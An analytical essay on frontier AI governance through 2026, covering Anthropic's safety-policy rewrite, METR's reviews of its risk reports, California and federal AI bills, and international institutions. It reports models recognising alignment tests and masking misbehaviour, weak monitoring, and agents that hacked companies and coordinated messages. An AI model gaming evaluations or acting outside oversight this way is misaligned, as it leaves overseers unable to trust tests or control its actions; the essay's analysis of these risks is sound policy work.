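Anthropic's safety goals appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Its risk reports have to explain why it went ahead with a model, and they cover models it uses only internally if it thinks they add significant risk. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective than its own and costs about the same.

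Later revisions were smaller. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it chose. It also specified that "doubling the pace" meant progress in AI capabilities overall, which is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

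Some of the roadmap's goals were easy to meet, such as launching ambitious security research projects. By April 2, Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic also set itself the harder goal of developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system.

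### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in his own name. He had expected models to cross a recognizable line early enough to prevent serious risk and with enough evidence to persuade governments. Instead, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in May 2025 would have been asking the world to act on uncertain evidence.

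Karnofsky also thought the next security targets were out of reach. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the next levels of capability, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He cited the research organization RAND, which said in a study that no one could currently achieve the highest level of security.

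Requirements this severe gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one. A suspicious reader will conclude that Anthropic removed the threshold just before it had to admit crossing it. In Anthropic's defense, it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, and these cover much of what the old threshold would have required.

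Finally, Karnofsky pointed to weak political will. Companies had introduced RSPs in 2023, when strong regulation looked more likely than at almost any time since. He had hoped that a consensus for rules strict enough to keep risks low would emerge, but none did. He expected that if Anthropic alone stopped in these conditions, it would look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

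### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever that condition arrives. He thought it would have been honest to describe the policy as an internal plan, published for transparency, that Anthropic might change at any time.

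Evan Hubinger, who had defended RSPs in 2023 as "pauses done right", replied that the text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the text could be rewritten was a separate matter. Karnofsky denied that revision was easy, since he had started pushing for it in February 2025 and it had taken a year. Both replies are accurate, but they don't answer Habryka. A promise that takes a year to undo is better than one that takes a day, but it still fails if the company starts undoing it a year before it would become hard to keep. Other readers said that people had chosen careers because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples they gave, though he guessed the complaint was partly true.

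Habryka's larger argument was about strategy. He said that in 2023 he and others had wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and that governments should limit the computing power companies could use for training. By his estimate, the community instead put most of its effort into tests and the commitments attached to them. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no support among policymakers for limiting the size of training runs, and more for rules tied to specific risks. Weak political will was a stronger argument against an immediate pause than against RSPs.

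Habryka answered that he had never expected much support. By early 2026, political interest in slowing AI was about where he had predicted in 2023, or slightly higher. He had valued an early pause mainly because it would make later ones easier to get. Karnofsky has the better evidence about what officials were willing to do, but it comes from years when many of the community's most respected members were asking officials for something milder. Nobody can know how officials would have responded to a united request for limits.

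Another reader questioned Karnofsky's claim that no regulation came close to requiring a pause. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The objection is a good one, because such a rule has the same structure as an if-then commitment and is backed by a regulator. However, the company still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, much as it did under the Seoul pledge. State laws that require developers to follow their own published frameworks have a similar weakness, because a company can rewrite its framework.

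### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but viewed it more favorably as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk even when that was false. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered more transparency. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

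They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but few people will notice a long report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic said, the company should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

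Their sharpest criticism was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" on reports that didn't require outside review. Version 3.0 required such a review only if Anthropic had heavily redacted the report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic arranged outside reviews before its policy required them. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

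Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring of models was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

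A reassuring conclusion that rests on a model's limited capability holds only while that capability stays limited. If the methods behind the conclusion would miss the change, outsiders are poorly placed to know when it no longer holds. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model that scores well on alignment tests may simply have learned in training how to pass them.

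A second review dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much greater access this time. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

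The reports revealed things that Anthropic had reasons to hide. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights several lapses described in the August edition, including AI agents with access to sensitive resources running without restrictions or monitoring. A company that had promised to pause after such a failure might have been slower to disclose it, as Karnofsky would expect.

### Models that suspect a test

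Alignment tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. They are informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use, and Shevlane and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether it would. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

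A simple example shows how much evidence this could cost. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation out of a hundred when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. Evaluators run 1,000 scenarios, and the model is suspicious in 960 of them. Only the other 40 can reveal anything, and the chance that all 40 go well is

0.99^40 ≈ 67%.

The evaluators would see a perfect record two times out of three, even though the model misbehaves regularly in use. If the model had treated all 1,000 scenarios as real use, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

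The example assumes the worst about the model. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is one, and may behave no differently as a result. But the test results can't show whether considering the possibility changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

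Capability tests are less vulnerable, since a model has to fail deliberately to mislead evaluators, and they can train it to try harder. Hubinger's 2023 plan relied on capability tests for this reason, but only while models were weak. METR's review suggests that Anthropic still relied mostly on that argument in 2026.

Even capability thresholds became harder to interpret. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest, Anthropic told investors in early November that it might imminently reach its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a November 10 filing. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim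 to have observed the doubling in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably fell short. Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold early, but its managers relied on a forecast, whereas thresholds were originally supposed to be decided by test results.

### Restraint without a promise

Under version 3.0, reaching that threshold did not require Anthropic to pause anything. Yet on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported slowing some of their training after incidents of misaligned behavior earlier in the year.

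These decisions count against the most cynical explanation of the rewrite, that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never accept a commercial loss for safety. A month before the release pause, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility and listed costly choices the company had made anyway, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively.

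Amodei still believes in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Practices that are easy to adopt could plausibly spread this way. The approach probably works less well for burdensome ones, because a rival can often keep a recruit by paying more, and Amodei himself now wants legislation. Voluntary restraint also gives outsiders little to rely on, since Anthropic chose when to pause its releases and can resume them when it likes.

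### Learning and politics

The community lost confidence in RSPs mainly because it learned that a company would change a costly promise before having to keep it. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had to choose between pausing and openly breaking its word. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, with or without the revision. If he was right, the premise that companies would keep their promises under competitive pressure was false from the start.

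Supporters had expected governments to turn voluntary practice into binding rules within a few years, and this partly happened. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks became a basis for laws in Europe, California and New York, though these laws mostly require companies to write and publish policies. Hubinger, whose case for RSPs had always depended on regulation, said after the rewrite that people should now put less weight on it.

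Karnofsky calls the revision a correction of design flaws and says that the weak prospects for global action were already known. The timing is partly consistent with his account. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, soon after a less sympathetic administration had taken office, but by then he had also spent some months advising Anthropic on how to carry out the policy. The inconclusive evidence about ASL-3 came later, so it could have strengthened his view but not prompted it.

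Critics had predicted much of this. In 2023 Campos explained why companies would not hold themselves back, as the commitments assumed, while they considered their rivals more dangerous. One participant in the 2026 discussion told Habryka that his view of RSPs had held up better than the participant's own. The critics preferred a direct limit on development, which remained untested. Hubinger and Karnofsky instead moved toward transparency, hoping that outsiders who can see the risks will demand the rules that companies would not impose on themselves.

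## State laws from SB 1047 to the federal bills of 2026

Supporters of company safety policies had always expected laws to replace those policies. The first US bill to come close to doing this for frontier models was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024.

### Why a state?

Advocates started with a state because Congress was unlikely to act soon, most of the leading companies were in California, and a large state's rules could become national practice.

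In December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The tracker leaves out defense policy. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress also passed rules that month on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Neither law required frontier developers to prevent catastrophes.

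The companies' location mattered less than it seemed, because a state can regulate any company that does business there and few developers could afford to give up California's customers. A headquarters also gives a company influence over the state through jobs, taxes and donations. When Governor Gavin Newsom explained his decision on SB 1047, one of his first points was that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

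The argument that a state law can shape national practice has held up well. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's testing rule protects customers in every state. Other states can also copy the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's later law, SB 53.

Car emissions are the usual precedent for the state strategy, since California's strict standards have long shaped what manufacturers sell nationally. But Congress gave California special permission to set those standards and has given no such permission for AI. The strategy therefore also depended on Congress not preempting state AI laws, that is, not overriding them with federal law.

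### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) that both houses passed in August 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of compute.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

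Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, not ones that other people had downloaded. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to work inside the company.

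Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year starting in 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds.

Liability was the most contentious part. Developers had to take "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law, and the attorney general could sue those who did not. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines would have been

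0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, then 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million,

and a court could also award damages. In deciding whether a developer had been careful, the court could compare its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company whose plan was much weaker than its rivals' would have been easier to sue, so voluntary company policies would have gained some legal force.

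The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, used the concept of a "hazardous capability", which included abilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis, also titled *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection), proposed ending an exemption for some models and adding outside audits. In August, legislators softened the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. They dropped a planned enforcement division and criminal penalties for perjury, restricted the attorney general's power to seek fines before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

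### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. After the August amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules.

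Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. He announced the same day that leading experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

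One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 implies that the bill covered too few models, while the other implies that it demanded too much. Exactly a year after vetoing it, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for the largest companies. The focus on large models therefore can't have been decisive in the veto. SB 53 did change how much those companies had to do.

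### The case against SB 1047

The bill's opponents had a good argument about open models, which anyone can download and modify. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider what other people might do to a model after its release. Since users can often remove a model's safeguards with a little retraining, the developer of a very capable open model might have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. Supporters could answer that nobody should release a model that strangers can easily turn into a weapon. Whether the bill would have harmed open research depends on how soon open models become that dangerous, and in 2024 the opponents could reasonably say that no model was that dangerous yet.

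The direct threat to small companies was weaker, because few start-ups spend $100 million training one model. But many build products on open models from large companies and would have suffered if those companies had stopped releasing them. After the veto, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at tremendous risk.

Opponents also wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender or a bomb. Regulating uses works well for AI in hiring or lending, where an identifiable business makes the decision and a regulator can punish it. It works less well for terrorism, since terrorists already ignore much harsher laws, and it offers little protection against a model that causes harm nobody asked for. The risk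 of unrequested harm became harder to dismiss in 2026. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and others that took over a German website to leave messages for each other.

### From liability to transparency

The experts Newsom recruited, led by Li and two others, published their report in June 2025. In July, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, based on their recommendations, according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) repeats the report's comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. By this reasoning, if AI companies know the most about the dangers of their models, the law should require them to share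 what they know.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. The legislature's version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The table shows the rewritten version, which takes effect in January 2027.

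| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as rewritten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer chooses its contents, publishes it and must follow it | Much the same as SB 53 |
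| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
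| State body | Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a large developer must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, but it decides how much risk to accept. The state can punish the developer for lying, failing to publish its plan or not following the plan. A California Legislature analysis puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that developers face no liability under SB 53 for harm their models cause.

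SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in one way, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Both laws also protect employees who report dangers, which may matter more than the fines if nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about a problem.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A stolen model counts only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model that hacks a website without hurting anyone would usually count only if it had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Irwin, OpenAI officials knew about the German incident for weeks before Reuters revealed it. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

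### Learning, or settling for what could pass?

There is a real argument for starting with transparency. Legislators who act too early may write bad rules into law, but if they wait for evidence, they may act too late. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way around this dilemma because it produces evidence that later laws can use. This could have persuaded a supporter of SB 1047 that California should not impose a duty of care before officials understood what careful developers do.

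The bill's sponsors do not seem to have reached that conclusion. On the day of the veto, their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Two of the three later sponsored SB 53. In September 2026, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for compulsory standards set by government, independent audits and evaluations of models before deployment. The letter said that transparency would "fall short" without binding rules.

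In 2026 these groups still wanted much of what they had wanted in 2024. They had supported SB 53 mostly as a compromise, because Newsom would sign it. What they had learned about the governor was useful for campaigning, but it did not show that liability was a bad idea. The experts' report may have changed some legislators' minds, but the sponsors' later demands suggest that it did not change the sponsors' minds.

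### The preemption fight

AI companies and their allies in Washington complained that 50 states could produce 50 conflicting sets of rules. For frontier safety, this was mostly a concern about future laws. MultiState (2025), which tracks legislation, counted 1,102 state AI bills that year. Only a dozen, or about 1%, were on AI safety, compared with 320 on deepfakes. New York then largely copied California, and a company can satisfy both states' deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

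A better argument for federal law is that people in other states never voted for California's governor, yet his decisions affect the models they use. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons that state testers lack. These are reasons to pass a good federal law, but the early preemption proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Republican governors and child-safety campaigners had fought it alongside AI safety groups, so the vote is better evidence of support for states' rights and child protection than of fear of AI catastrophe.

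An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed later that year. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some of their broadband funding and called for legislation to override the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI during this period. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

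The politics changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, and that the shift was most visible among Trump's officials. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the override as limited to laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

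Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

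The sponsors moved quickly anyway. On July 23 they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that this took only seven weeks. Then progress slowed. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would have given companies a duty of care and let the government block models, but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

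This was a harder choice for safety advocates than the 2025 moratorium, because they would now get something in return. Their terms, set out in the ARI letter, were that Congress should create a strong minimum standard and let states go beyond it.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee that OpenAI's president helped fund, chose Alex Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Bores, a New York assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, and the campaign against him showed other state legislators that writing such a law could bring national money against them. Public First Action, which Anthropic helped fund, led the spending on the safety side.

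Before the November 2026 elections, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the safety groups did well (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). The Democratic victory is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted any particular AI law, but it gives the committee chairs to a party whose members have been proposing stronger rules. For example, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, supported a larger federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

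### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's main test. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Outside evaluators would examine companies and their models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

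*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects criticism from safety advocates. Evaluators would certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft did not also require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

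The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set its own standards for evaluators or safe models, and only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules if they proved too weak.

Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved, because an official who can block any model on his own authority can use that power to punish a company he dislikes, and Hashim acknowledges that the Trump administration had treated Anthropic capriciously. But a court can guard against such abuse and still consider both kinds of harm, so this concern doesn't justify the one-sided test. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than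 the FRONTIER Act's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Three federal bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

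Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original version, has not formally backed the revision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations but adds licensing, so developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice.

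The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of its research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

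The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. California dropped liability to get SB 53 signed, but it is now back in a bill with a Republican sponsor. The idea of a compulsory shutdown has returned too. Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

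The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 15-fold (6^1.5) during those 18 months. Any of the three bills would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

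### Why the focus moved to Congress

Advocates turned from state to federal legislation mainly because circumstances changed. Until 2025 they had good reason to think Congress would not regulate frontier developers. In 2026 a powerful hacking model, a summer of incidents with rogue agents and an election made federal legislation look possible. Within a few months the White House, a Republican committee chair and Democrats in both houses all became more interested in regulation, and few of them were following the safety community's lead. The shift fits Kingdon's idea of a window of opportunity better than it fits a change of mind about which government should act.

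The preemption fight also drew advocates to Washington, since Congress could override whatever they won in California. They could have foreseen this, because SB 1047 itself said that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Experience with transparency laws strengthened the case for binding rules, but many of the same groups had wanted such rules since 2024, so that experience explains less of the move than preemption does. AI's popularity as an issue may have increased the number of competing bills, but the groups that had worked on state laws had other reasons to go to Congress.

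Advocates still insist on keeping state laws, partly because the federal effort may fail. No federal frontier bill had become law by December 4.

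## International institutions and agreements

Even the strictest federal bills would bind only companies that do business in the United States. If American developers had to slow down, Chinese developers could continue, and an accident or model theft there could still hurt Americans. In 2023, many people in the safety community hoped international institutions would close this gap.

### Six jobs for an international body

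*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) groups the proposals by what each institution would do. It describes four possible institutions, none of which would ban anything, so the last row of the table is not from the paper.

| Job | Precedent | Version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Climate change panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | Little research to summarize, and political pressure |
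| Setting standards | Civil aviation organization (ICAO) | Advanced AI Governance Organization | AI changes faster than committees agree |
| Inspecting | Atomic energy agency (IAEA) | The same organization, possibly | Fear of cheating and of losing secrets |
| Pooling research | Particle physics laboratory (CERN) | AI Safety Project | Companies guard their models |
| Sharing benefits | Vaccine alliance (Gavi) | Frontier AI Collaborative | Useful AI can also be dangerous |
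| Banning | Protocol on blinding laser weapons | A treaty against superintelligence | One country outside it could be enough to defeat it |

The IPCC summarizes existing research. For one assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Governments approve key documents line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown, but their changes must be consistent with the scientists' full report. AI has no comparable body of research, and experts disagree about whether extinction is a real risk, so an AI panel would have less protection from governments that wanted a particular answer. Bengio leads the nearest equivalent, the International AI Safety Report, which doesn't require governments to approve its text.

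The IAEA can do its job because a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that only large plants can produce. Advanced chips are also scarce and hard to make. But the agency mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 let five countries keep theirs. An AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, which makes the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow a closer precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, has also survived failures, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty could not survive one such failure.

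CERN let European countries share machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone, and its discoveries had little direct military or commercial value. AI companies can pay for their own clusters and want to keep their findings private. A joint project is most plausible for safety research, which every developer could use. But Ho, Barnhart and colleagues worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that visiting researchers might copy the models they studied.

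### The premises behind an agreement

The case for a binding agreement assumes that the danger crosses borders, that no country will slow down alone, that countries can check each other's compliance, and that the great powers will agree to it.

Few dispute the first assumption, since people can misuse a model far from where its developer trained it. The second is too strong, because a country might accept a short delay on its own, though perhaps not a longer one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

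Checking compliance is partly possible already. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. This would show that declared chips stayed where they were, but not what they were computing or whether the country had others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that openness to inspectors conflicts with security, and that it is much harder to prove that a secret project doesn't exist than to prove that one does. Governments have faced both problems before, and they negotiated inspections for chemical weapons but failed to do so for biological ones.

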